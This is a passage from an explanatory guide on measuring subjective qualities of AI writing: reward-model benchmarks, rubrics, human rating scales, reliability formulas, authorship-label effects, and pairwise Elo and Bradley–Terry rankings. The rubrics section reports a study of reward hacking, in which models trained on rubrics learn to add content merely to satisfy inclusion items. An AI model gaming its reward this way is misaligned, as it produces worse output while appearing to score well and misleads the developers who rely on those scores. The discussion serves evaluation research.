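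The rule for accepting pairs excludes much of the variation in readers' tastes. If one annotator loved a joke, another hated it and a third didn't mind it, the pair would probably be left out. In the remaining pairs, trained annotators saw a clear difference in quality. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6. Such pairs should be fairly easy to judge, which makes scores near 50% more surprising. But one annotator in three may have disagreed with any given label, so even a very good judge would fall short of 100%.

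Later tests support the low scores better than the high one. Xu and colleagues ran RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark and got 59.8%, far below 81.8%. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave a sample of the pairs to eight judges, including newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6. The judges scored between 51% and 64%.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs more cleanly by training both from the same three base models. Professional screenwriters had chosen the better story in each of 500 test pairs. The sequence-based versions matched their choices on 52% to 54% of pairs, and the generative versions on 64% to 68%. However, the generative models were also trained on reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the design was not the only difference. By contrast, in *RMGAP* (2026), a test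 of reward models on diverse preferences, a sequence-based model scored 67.7% on writing and a generative one scored 62.4%. The generative model did better on reasoning tasks, at 65.7%, perhaps because the writing texts were long.

It is therefore still unclear which design is better for judging style. There is much clearer evidence that a reward model can be excellent at detecting errors but mediocre at distinguishing good writing from dull writing. A developer who has tested a reward model only on errors has no good reason to trust its scores for warmth or humour.

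### Preferences with a planted answer

A *planted preference* is one that the researcher builds into the test, so the right answer is known in advance. It is a useful compromise between testing word limits and testing real taste. For example, the researcher invents a customer who wants brisk letters, writes a brisk letter and a warm one, and checks whether the judge picks the brisk one for that customer. A simulated user is a profile made of several such preferences.

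Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, used this method on a large scale. They gave each simulated user a set of values, based on real answers to the World Values Survey, and a preference on each of four matters of style:

- long or concise answers;
- hard or easy reading;
- confident or hesitant wording;
- a warm or cold tone.

Pairing 18 sets of values with all 16 combinations of style produced 288 users. GPT-4o wrote the answers in every style, and six reward models and LLM judges had to pick the answer that suited each user.

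Equal numbers of simulated users like and dislike each style, so an evaluator can't do well by applying its own preferences to everyone. One that always chose the longer answer would be right for only half of the users. This balance matters because, without a profile, five of the six evaluators leaned towards longer answers, and some also favoured colder and more difficult ones.

When shown only the preferences relevant to a question, the best evaluators chose correctly more than 99% of the time. With the user's full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style, none reached 75%. They could apply the relevant preferences but had trouble finding them in a full profile. Accuracy was about three points lower for warmth than for the other styles. When one answer had the right style and the other had the right values, and the instructions prioritized neither,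 the evaluators chose the one with the right style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points.

The 99% partly reflects how Ghate and colleagues chose their material. They kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 made the right choice when it saw just the relevant preferences. A human check found 98.6% of a sample valid, so the labels seem sound, but the filter may have removed harder cases of warmth. The standard for a warm answer also comes from GPT-4o. An evaluator that passes has shown that it can match a stated preference to a clearly warm or cold text, but it may still misjudge a letter whose warmth real customers disagree about.

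A planted answer is also useless if something else gives it away, for example if all the right answers follow the same template. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested for this by training simple classifiers to spot the right answers from style alone. Their accuracy never got above 65%, but that is still better than guessing, so style must have carried some information. Paraphrasing the answers changed the reward models' accuracy by about two points at most, so the models were probably responding to the content.

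### Breaking a soft preference into a checklist

A *rubric* is a checklist, like the 14 tests for stories, and its score is the sum of its item scores, usually with different weights. A judge might decide whether the shop's letter is considerate by checking it for an apology, the new delivery date and instructions on what the customer should do next.

Some rubric items are almost as objective as a word count, but others are as subjective as the original question. Xu and colleagues' system wrote a rubric for a user's question about whether a thumb war is violent. It had two hard rules, one of which required the answer to address thumb wars directly. That rule was valuable because other judges had preferred an answer about real wars. The rubric also included the principle that the answer should keep a respectful and empathetic tone, which is more subjective.

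Rubrics help most where quality has many separate parts. Chen, Dong and colleagues gave eight judges a rubric for one set of research reports, and the judges' average agreement with experts rose from 54.8% to 70.8%. On the creative pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, the same judges averaged 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. GPT-5.2 improved by nearly five points, and most of the others got slightly worse.

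Training can improve rubrics. Xu and colleagues used one model to write a rubric for each request and another to judge a pair of answers by it. They trained the models in turn, rewarding the one being trained when the verdict matched the preference in the data. Without training on creative writing, the system reached 63.2% accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench, compared with 60.3% for an earlier rubric-based system, but it still misjudged more than a third of the pairs.

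Lists may suit creative work badly for two reasons. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) objects that a rubric's writer fixes its items in advance, while a good story may succeed in a way nobody anticipated. *QUIET* (2026) objects that adding up items ignores how they affect each other. An apology and a joke might each improve the shop's letter but together make it sound insincere, yet a rubric with a point for each would give the letter with both the top score. This is close to Sibley's complaint about adding up features. A rubric can partly meet this objection with an item such as "the joke does not undercut the apology", or with a rule that cancels points, but only for combinations its writer has thought of.

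Rubrics become riskier when developers train on them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers sorted 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, while 8.6% rewarded it for leaving something out. After training, the share of inclusion items that models satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of omission items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Models trained this way learn to add things, which is a serious fault for tone because an unnecessary apology, for example, often spoils a letter.

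Developers can also test a rubric before they use it. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), researchers planted known defects in rubrics written by experts and identified each defect from measurements of the rubric alone. They planted one defect at a time, but a bad rubric in ordinary use may have several overlapping defects.

### A test set of six preferences

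The shop could combine these methods in one test. It would take 50 real delivery problems, have the old and the new model each write a letter about every problem, and repeat this for six preferences.

| Preference | Measure | Likely error | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 words | A program counts the words | Programs differ on hyphens, dates and greetings | The model can keep to a number |
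| Grade 6 or below | The Flesch–Kincaid formula | It misses difficult grammar and rare short words | The model can shorten its words and sentences |
| More formal | The word-class formula, and readers who pick the more formal of two letters | The formula rewards nouns; readers may go by length | If both agree, the letters sound more formal as well as scoring higher |
| As warm as the customer wants | The model writes for two simulated customers, one who wants warmth and one who wants brevity; readers pick the warmer letter | Real customers are less consistent, and longer letters may seem warmer | The model can adjust its warmth to a stated wish |
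| More original | Experienced writers rank the letter among 20 others about the same problem | They may reward polish, and the rank depends on the other letters | The letter stands out from this set |
| Funny | The shop's customers say whether the letter amused them | Senses of humour differ, and people may be polite | The new letters amuse more of these customers than the old ones did |

The shop should also check separately that every letter gives the right delivery date, for the reasons given in the discussion of tone. It should test each preference alone before combining them. Warm letters tend to be longer, so a model that can't write a warm letter in under 40 words may still be able to write a warm letter with no word limit, or a short one that needn't be warm.

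The preferences in the lower rows need a comparison that the word limit doesn't. Suppose customers find the new model's letters no funnier than the old one's. Before blaming the training method, the shop could mix in some letters by a professional comedy writer. If customers don't find those any funnier either, the measure can't detect humour in this setting, perhaps because people waiting for a parcel aren't in the mood for jokes, and the model's score is weak evidence of how funny it is. If they do find the comedy writer's letters funnier, the problem is more likely to be the model. This check partly does for humour what counting words does for length, although it can't prove that the measure would detect a smaller improvement.

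The shop should also run all six tests even if the new model fails the first one. If 20 of 50 letters are over the limit, that is clear evidence that the method hasn't taught the model to count, but the model might still have become much better at judging how warm a customer wants a letter to be.

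## Human ratings on a scale

The shop can also have people give each letter an *absolute rating*, which is a score on a scale for one text on its own, such as 5 out of 7 for warmth. The shop would average the scores for each model's 50 letters and compare the two averages. This method is cheap and easy to explain, but raters can interpret a 5 differently, so most of the work in a rating study goes into getting them to use the numbers in the same way.

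### The question and the scale

If the shop asks "How good is this letter?", one rater may judge the apology while another judges how easy it is to find the delivery date. Asking "How warm does this letter sound?" gets both to judge the same attribute, but the shop then needs another question to learn whether that much warmth would suit the customer.

A single overall score saves time but can hide a trade-off. In *How Creative is AI writing*, Asano and Bastos had 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing rank the endings of 25 Japanese stories. The endings that people and AI wrote together ranked first for quality but last for originality, so choosing by quality alone would have meant choosing the least original endings.

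Separate scores can also show why an overall score changed. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, people wrote stories without AI on one day and with it on the next. Overall quality changed less favorably for writers who took little part in the ideas and the outline than for those who used AI as a copilot, mainly because the less involved writers' stories were less interesting and less coherent. These writers' average score for interest fell from 4.96 to 4.72. But each added question makes the task longer, and a rater's answer to one question may influence the next.

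Labels on the scale points stop one rater from using 4 for a friendly letter and another from using it for a chilly one. *Anchor texts*, which are examples at fixed points on the scale, make the labels more concrete. The shop might use these:

| Score | Label | Anchor text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cold | "Order lost. Replacement Thursday." |
| 4 | Friendly but impersonal | "Sorry about this. Your replacement will arrive on Thursday." |
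| 7 | Written by someone who cares about this customer | "I'm so sorry, especially with your daughter's birthday on Friday. A replacement will reach you on Thursday, and I'll check that it has." |

Each of these anchors is longer than the one before, so raters could learn from them that long letters are warm. The shop should add a long cold letter and a short warm one. Even with good anchors, raters learn what the shop means by warmth, but a customer who is reassured by a brisk, competent letter might have scored the first one higher.

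### Running the study

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend one or more practice rounds, with a researcher at hand to answer questions. They also recommend keeping tasks short, because tired raters make mistakes, and running a small pilot study. If two pilot raters disagree because only one thought "warm" included politeness, the researchers can fix the instructions before paying for the full study.

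Raters should not know which model wrote a letter, because they may favour the one they expect to be better. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* describes a blind evaluation of 293 short stories, some of them by writers who had used AI for ideas. Each rater read six stories, one at a time and in random order, and scored their style, novelty and usefulness. The raters then saw the stories again and estimated how likely it was that AI had written each one. The researchers revealed whether the writer had used AI only after the raters had given these estimates, so the information could not affect the scores.

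Asking raters to guess the source at the end also shows how well the researchers hid it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged whether a person or a language model had written the reasons for a choice, and they were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. The shop can make guessing harder by removing giveaways such as an opening line that announces the letter.

Each rater needs to see the letters in a different random order, with both models' letters mixed together. This takes almost no extra effort, and it prevents one letter from always following an especially warm one, which would make it seem colder. If raters scored the old model's letters in March and the new model's in June, a change in the letters could not be separated from a change in the raters.

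Attention checks catch people who click without reading. The shop might insert a line telling raters to choose 2, or show the same letter twice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, two studies traced most bad data in online research to poor methods and fraudulent respondents, although AI agents are a growing threat. An agent could easily follow an instruction to choose 2, so this check works better against careless people than against software. A check also needs a right answer. If the shop excluded everyone who gave its favourite joke a low score for humour, it would remove people who don't share its taste.

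### Whose idea of warmth the raters apply

Training raters on a detailed rubric usually makes them agree more, but they may agree because they have stopped using their own taste. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to have people label data. *Descriptive* annotation encourages raters to give their own views, so the results are a survey of what individuals believe. *Prescriptive* annotation has raters apply one view set out in the guidelines, so that developers can train a model to apply it to new texts.

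"How warm does this letter sound to you?" is a descriptive question. A prescriptive version might give two points for an apology, two for mentioning what the customer ordered, and one for offering help. Two raters can both be correct when they answer the descriptive question differently, but if their scores differ under the prescriptive rules, at least one of them has made a mistake.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues regard both approaches as legitimate and want researchers to choose one and say which they chose. Scores from raters trained to apply a definition are misleading when reported as readers' opinions. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to get their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category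 as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime drama full of fights. A definition that counted every blow could produce this result, since home videos often show people being hit by things, but few viewers would call the two programmes equally violent.

In *The Empirical Variability of Narrative Perceptions of Social Media Texts*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) took the descriptive approach to "story", a word that researchers usually define themselves. They asked 255 online workers whether social media posts told a story, and why. The workers gave 2,496 answers about 502 posts, and the researchers used their reasons to list what makes a text feel like a story. Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique is also descriptive, because the judges decide what "creative" means.

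Prescriptive studies are easier to check when raters record which guideline led to each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this because researchers normally lose that information. If the shop found that nearly all its high warmth scores came from the rule about apologies, it would know it had mostly measured apologising. Recording the rule takes longer, but it makes disputes about the definition much easier to settle.

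The shop wants to know how its customers react to warmth and humour, so it should keep the training for those qualities descriptive. Raters can practise with the form and see the full range of letters without anyone telling them the right score. Prescriptive training is better for a company rule, such as apologising exactly once.

### Why averages can be dependable when individuals are not

Suppose a single rater's reliability for warmth is 0.30. Then, of every 100 units of variance in the scores, 30 come from differences between the letters and 70 from the raters' moods, habits and mistakes. If five people score each letter, averaging their scores keeps the 30 units but cuts the 70 to 70/5 = 14, so the reliability of the average is 30 / (30 + 14) = 0.68. With ten raters, it is 30 / (30 + 7) = 0.81.

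The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result for any number of raters, *k*, and any single-rater reliability, *r*:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Each extra rater adds less than the one before. In this example, getting from 0.81 to 0.90 would take 11 more raters per letter, for a total of 21.

Real ratings follow the formula fairly well. In Diallo and colleagues' experiment on emotion, the reliability of one rater was 0.24 for sadness, so the formula predicts 0.76 for the average of ten. The reported reliability was 0.71, and the predictions for the other five emotions were also slightly too high.

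The formula assumes that raters share one underlying scale, so that each score is the letter's true value plus an error unrelated to other raters' errors. If half the shop's customers give the joke about the parcel's holiday 7 for humour and the other half give it 1, a hundred raters will average about 4, and so will another hundred, even though no customer thinks the joke deserves a 4. Averaging also can't remove an error that most raters share, such as mistaking length for warmth.

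Rating more letters may be a better use of the money than hiring more raters per letter. Suppose the shop can pay for 500 ratings of each model, either ten ratings for each of 50 letters or one rating for each of 500 letters. With a single-rater reliability of 0.30 and enough different raters, the second plan gives a margin of error about half as large for the model's average warmth. Ten ratings per letter measure those 50 letters more precisely but add no information about the other letters the model might write. The first plan is better if the shop wants to rank individual letters or check a formula against readers' judgments.

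### How scales go wrong

Some raters rarely give more than 4, and others rarely give less. Suppose Anna gives every letter from the old model a 2 and every letter from the new model a 3, while Ben gives them 5 and 6. Both find the new letters one point warmer. But if Anna happens to read 40 new letters and 10 old ones, and Ben reads 10 new and 40 old, the new model averages 3.6 and the old one 4.4, so the new model looks colder even though both raters found it warmer.

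The shop can prevent this by giving every rater the same number of letters from each model. It could also subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores, but this assumes that Anna is strict. If she instead got an unusually cold batch, the correction would hide that.

Raters' standards can also drift. After thirty letters that begin "I'm so sorry", the next apology may sound hollow. Showing the letters in random order spreads this effect over both models but does not remove it. The shop can measure the drift by showing raters the same letter near the start and again near the end, though this uses up a few ratings.

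A *ceiling effect* occurs when so many texts get the top score that better ones can't be rated higher. The preferred English texts in WritingPreferenceBench scored 2.9 out of 3, which left almost no room for higher scores. A pilot would reveal the problem, and the shop could then add a higher point to its scale, such as "the warmest letter a company has ever sent me".

The *halo effect* is the tendency for one impression to affect every score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely related to be believable. The readers in Tutone and colleagues' study may have done something similar. To test for a halo, the shop could put a wrong delivery date in a warm letter and tell raters about the mistake. If the warmth score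 drops, raters are partly marking the letter as a whole. Having different people rate each dimension reduces the problem but needs many more raters.

Raters also judge a text against what they have just read. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Marzena Karpinska, Nader Akoury and Mohit Iyyer had English teachers and online workers rate stories by people and by GPT-2, an early language model. Only the teachers' scores separated the human stories from the model's, even though the workers had been strictly screened. The workers did better when they saw a human story alongside the model's.

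The human story probably showed the workers what a good answer to the prompt looked like. But the model's score then depended partly on the story next to it, as scores do under Amabile's technique. Karpinska and colleagues also reviewed 45 papers on generated text and found that most omitted crucial details of how they had collected ratings from online workers. Without those details, readers can't tell whether two papers' scores are comparable.

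### What an authorship label changes

Telling readers that AI wrote a text usually lowers its score. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a study by Haoran Chu and a co-author in which readers rated stories poorly when told that AI had written them, whether or not it had.

Labeling a story as AI-assisted rather than AI-written may not improve its ratings. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a series of experiments in which readers who learned that a person had used AI as a tool judged the story as harshly as if AI had written it alone. The best explanation the researchers found was that readers saw the writing as less authentic. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, which seems to describe the same research, adds that the researchers tried to reduce the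 penalty, but it persisted.

*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* shows the size of the penalty in people's ratings of how much they empathised with a story. When the author was hidden, human stories averaged 4.01 and ChatGPT's 3.83. When readers knew the author, the averages were 4.10 and 3.61, so the gap grew from 0.18 to 0.49. In another comparison, ChatGPT based its story on one that the reader had told. These stories averaged 4.30 against 3.96 for human stories when the author was hidden, but only 4.02 against 3.93 when readers knew, a difference that chance could explain.

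Appel, Malecki and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI label made readers less absorbed in fiction set in the present day but had a smaller effect on science fiction.

People may rate a text lower without being less willing to read it. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson gave people the first half of a story written by AI and varied what they said about its author. They then measured how much of their pay people would give up, and how long they would spend on a dull transcription task, to read the ending. Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it less favourably, but they gave up about as much money and time as the others.

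Hiding the author is therefore right for comparing two models' writing. But if the shop plans to tell customers that AI wrote the letter, it should also test the letter with that notice attached.

### The study behind Time's report

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published a study of this kind in *Judgment and Decision Making*. An earlier version is called *Bot or not*. Time reported on the study in August 2026 under the headline *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging*.

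In the rating experiment, 1,682 people each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. Half were told correctly whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the story, and half were told the opposite, which let the researchers separate the effect of the writing from that of the label. The AI stories were versions of the three human ones, according to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 新京报.

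Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Telling readers that a person wrote a story raised its rating by about 3%. Il Foglio wrongly says that everyone read all six stories, so its percentages deserve some caution, but *Bot or not* reports the same pattern. If the two effects add up, readers would still rate an honestly labelled AI story about 3% higher for quality than an honestly labelled human one. That difference is small, since even 6% would be only 0.3 points if the human stories averaged 5 out of 7.

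Each story had about 280 readers, so its average rating should be very dependable. The comparison between people and AI is much less dependable because it rests on three pairs of stories. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* shows how much the choice of texts can affect the result. Its participants compared the quality of ten pairs of short texts. They saw no difference in six pairs, rated the human text higher in one, and rated the AI text higher in three, where the human text was informal, with typos and unfinished sentences. A study that used only those three pairs would have found a clear preference for the AI text.

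The published stories in the Villanova study were presumably free of typos, but they may have been harder to read. The researchers suggest that the AI versions were clearer and stated their themes more openly, while the human ones left more for readers to work out. Someone reading a single story for a survey might like that clarity more than a literary editor would. ChatGPT also worked from a human story each time, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have invented an equally good plot.

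In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each one. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Sears and Weisberg conclude that readers did no better than chance. But if each guess was a choice between a person and AI, 39% is well below the 50% expected by chance, so many readers must have mistaken the AI stories for human ones. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed more accurately, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

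Even when a study hides the author, raters may guess who wrote each story and score it accordingly, so wrong guesses could affect the results. If readers took 61% of the AI stories for human work but only 39% of the human ones, the AI stories would receive the 3% bonus for human authorship more often. Their advantage would be 0.22 × 3%, or about 0.7%, much smaller than the 6% difference in quality.

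## Pairwise comparison

If the shop had shown Anna and Ben an old letter and a new one and asked which was warmer, both would have picked the new one, and Anna's strictness would not have affected the result. In a *pairwise comparison*, a reader has to notice a difference between two texts but doesn't have to turn it into a number.

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone explained in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) how such choices can produce a scale. He assumed that a thing makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions follow a bell curve around an average. A reader comparing two letters picks the one that makes the higher impression at that moment. The further apart the two averages are, the more often readers pick the same letter, so the share of readers who pick it shows the distance between the averages, even if readers mean different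 things by a rating of 5. Thurstone used comparisons to scale things that have no physical measure, such as the seriousness of crimes.

### From wins to a score

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry (1952), in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*, used a simpler formula that gives almost the same results. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already applied it to chess tournaments in 1929. Each competitor has a strength, *s*, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

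P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose the shop is comparing three models. For each pairing, readers see 30 pairs of letters and pick the warmer letter in each.

| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 18–12 |
| B against C | 18–12 |
| A against C | 26–4 |

In total, A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16. The best-fitting strengths are those that make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. To find them by hand, give every model a strength of 1 and then repeat this step, adding up the bracket over the model's opponents:

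new strength = wins / Σ [comparisons / (own strength + opponent's strength)]

In the first round, A gets 44 / (30/2 + 30/2) = 1.47, B gets 1.00 and C gets 0.53. Putting those numbers back into the formula gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46. After more rounds, the strengths settle at a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1. With those strengths, A should beat B in 20 of 30 comparisons and C in 24 of 30, which adds up to the 44 wins it actually had.

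The individual results match less exactly. A beat B 18 times rather than 20, and beat C 26 times rather than 24. The model has only one number for each competitor, so it can't reproduce every pairing. Chance could easily explain gaps this small.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess:

A's lead over B in points = 400 × log₁₀(s_A / s_B)

A is twice as strong as B, so it leads by 120 points. With the average set at 1,000, A has 1,120 points, B has 1,000 and C has 880. Dividing a lead by 400 and raising 10 to that power gives the leader's odds of winning, which convert to a win rate. A lead of 100 points means odds of 10^0.25, or 1.78 to 1, so the leader should win 1.78 / 2.78 = 64% of comparisons.

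Sometimes a reader finds two letters equally warm. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side, whereas Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, leave ties out. This choice can greatly change the size of a lead. If A wins 10 comparisons out of 30, loses 6 and ties 14, counting ties as half-wins gives it 17 out of 30, a lead of 47 Elo points. Leaving ties out gives it 10 out of 16, a lead of 89 Elo points. The second figure is larger because it covers only the readers who saw a difference, while the first covers all of them.

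The number of votes limits how small a difference a pairwise comparison can detect. The usual 95% margin of error for a win rate *p* after *n* votes is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). With 400 votes and a win rate near 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 400) = 0.049, or about five percentage points. If a model wins 55% of 400 votes, its true win rate could be from just over 50% to just under 60%, so the result is barely distinguishable from a draw. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

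Even that calculation assumes the votes are independent. If 40 customers judge ten pairs each, one customer who likes jokes can cast ten votes for the joking letters, so the shop learns less from those 400 votes than it would from 400 votes cast by different people.

### What a comparison hides

A vote records which text won but not why. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to infer the reasons from votes on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4-Turbo rated the two answers in each pair on properties such as humour, politeness and novelty, and a regression then estimated how much each of 29 properties raised an answer's chance of winning. Novelty mattered most to voters in creative writing, while length mattered most in casual conversation and questions about values. Across all kinds of request, an answer with fewer severe errors won about 63% of the time, other things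 being equal, but having fewer minor errors made no difference. The results depend on how GPT-4-Turbo rated properties such as novelty and error, and the answers came from early models, but they still show that a single win rate can hide differences in what voters prefer from task to task.

A win also doesn't show that the winner was good. If the shop's old model writes cold letters, the new one could win 90% of comparisons and still be too cold for most customers. Elo scores have the same limitation, because adding 100 to every model's score would not change any predicted win rate. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Arena voters can choose "A is better", "B is better", "tie", or "both are bad". The last option adds some of the missing information, as long as researchers don't count it as an ordinary tie.

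The position of a text can affect the result. Suppose a quarter of readers always pick the letter on the left, and the rest prefer model A's letter 60% of the time. A would then win 70% of comparisons when its letter is on the left and 45% when it is on the right. Putting each model's letter on the left in half of the comparisons gives A 57.5%, so A still wins, but its lead looks smaller than it is.

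Position bias seems to depend on the setting. There was no sign of it in about 137,000 French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, where the answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time. Arena did find a bias towards the answer on the left in a new kind of comparison, which interrupts an ordinary chat with two competing answers. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena corrected for this in May 2026 by adding position to the Bradley–Terry calculation.

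Comparisons can even go round in a circle. Take three letters, one warm, one funny and one brief, and three customers who rank them differently:

| Customer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Warm | Funny | Brief |
| Student | Funny | Brief | Warm |
| Mechanic | Brief | Warm | Funny |

Suppose three customers compare three letters in pairs. The warm letter beats the funny one, the funny one beats the brief one, and the brief one beats the warm one, each by two votes to one. The group has no favourite even though each customer's preferences are consistent. The Bradley–Terry model would give the three letters equal strength and predict a draw in each pairing, although one letter wins two-thirds of the votes every time. A single reader's preferences can also be circular, for example if they notice warmth in one pair and length in the next.

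This matters for large leaderboards because most pairs of models are rarely or never compared directly. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, the calculation predicts that A would beat C, which is wrong when the three form a cycle. The shop can look for cycles by comparing the predicted result of each pairing with the actual result, as in the example with three models.

### Preferred or more creative

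The text a reader prefers may not be the one they find more creative. A reader may think a landlord is a more creative metaphor for time than a river, but still choose the river for a sympathy card. Readers therefore need to know both which attribute to judge and what the text is for. In *Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three people compare the creativity of 400 pairs of texts. The reliability of their judgments was 0.59 without context and 0.75 when both texts answered the same request. For example, "Your neighbor's alarm" is an odd phrase on its own, but a good joke in reply to "What else wakes you up besides an alarm?"

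Although Cao and colleagues recommend comparisons, they used ratings to make the pairs for their main test. Thirty people rated the creativity of texts on a four-point scale. In each pair, the text with the higher average was labeled more creative, provided the gap was more than 0.3. The averages had a reliability of 0.92. If all 30 people rated every text, a single rater's reliability is about 0.28 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The labels therefore reliably show which text a panel finds more creative, but any one reader may well disagree.

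Pairwise comparisons can also ask which text has more of a particular fault. *SlopBench* (2026) shows visitors two texts and asks which is "sloppier", meaning more like repetitive AI writing, and lets them mark both. By the site's count, visitors marked both in 378 of 1,587 votes. If the site had asked which text they preferred, many of those votes would have counted as wins for the less bad text.

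Arena ranks models on creative writing by asking voters the general question of which answer is better and counting the votes on creative-writing requests. The ranking therefore shows which models' stories and poems people prefer. Those preferences may depend on originality, polish, length or how closely the text followed the request.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. It hides the models' names until a visitor has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it counts only votes cast before the names appear, so a model's reputation can't directly influence the ranking. Some voters may still recognise a model by its style.

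Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports each language model's score with a margin of error and a range of possible ranks. To find a model's worst possible rank, Arena counts the other models whose highest plausible score is above that model's lowest plausible score, then adds one. On 3 March 2026, for example, the leader in creative writing had 1,487 points with a margin of 18, so its score could have been as low as 1,469. Seven other models had plausible scores above 1,469, so by Arena's figures the leader's true rank could have been anywhere from first to eighth.

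In August 2024, the site's operators tested how far the look of an answer affected its chances. They added four features to the calculation: length, headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) calls this *style control*. For length alone, the calculation is:

ln(odds that A wins) = ln(s_A) − ln(s_B) + γ × *d*

Here *d* is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and γ measures how much *d* affects votes. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra words count for more in a short text. For letters of 39 and 19 words, *d* is 20/58, or 0.34, but for letters of 219 and 199 words it is 0.05. The operators also rescaled the features before fitting so that their effects could be compared.

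Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold. If two models are equally strong but one gives answers one standard deviation longer, the model with longer answers has odds of winning of e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, a win rate of 56%. If the new model wins 60% of votes against the old one and its letters are always longer by that amount, its expected win rate after the adjustment is only 54%.

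When the calculation included all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Later studies disagree about which feature matters most. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected 795 votes, lists and bold text had larger effects than length. Zilinskas and colleagues found that each standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for length and other features, compared with 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% win rate only to about 53%, but a model that uses a lot of bold gets that advantage across many votes.

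The separate figures are less certain than they look, because long answers also tend to have more lists, headings and bold text. In the French data, the apparent effects of headings and lists each fell by about 60% once the calculation included the other kinds of formatting. The combined effect on the ranking was still large, since adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

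It is also unclear whether the raw ranking or the one adjusted for formatting is better. A heading may win votes because it looks impressive, or because it helps the reader find the answer. Zilinskas and colleagues checked their rankings against seven tests of ability, such as science questions and programming. The adjustment slightly weakened the agreement with all seven, although chance could explain each change. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

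### When readers are judging style

Removing the effect of style makes sense for someone comparing models' accuracy, but less sense for the shop, which wants to know whose letters sound warmer. Arena illustrated the problem when it extended style control to emoji and tone. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

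An adjustment like that would remove much of what the shop is trying to measure. A model that wins because its letters are friendly would lose that advantage, and its score would reflect everything except tone.

The average effect of a tone on users' preferences may also not hold for a particular request. For example, a cheerful reply to "Roast me" doesn't do what the user asked. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time on Arena, probably because some users ask a model to insult them for fun.

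Length is a harder case because it can be part of how a letter conveys warmth. "I'm so sorry, especially with your daughter's birthday on Friday" takes more words than "Sorry". The result without a length adjustment should come first because it compares the letters as customers would actually receive them. The adjusted result shows whether the new model's letters are warmer than equally long letters from the old one, so it can warn the shop that the new model may have learned only to write more.

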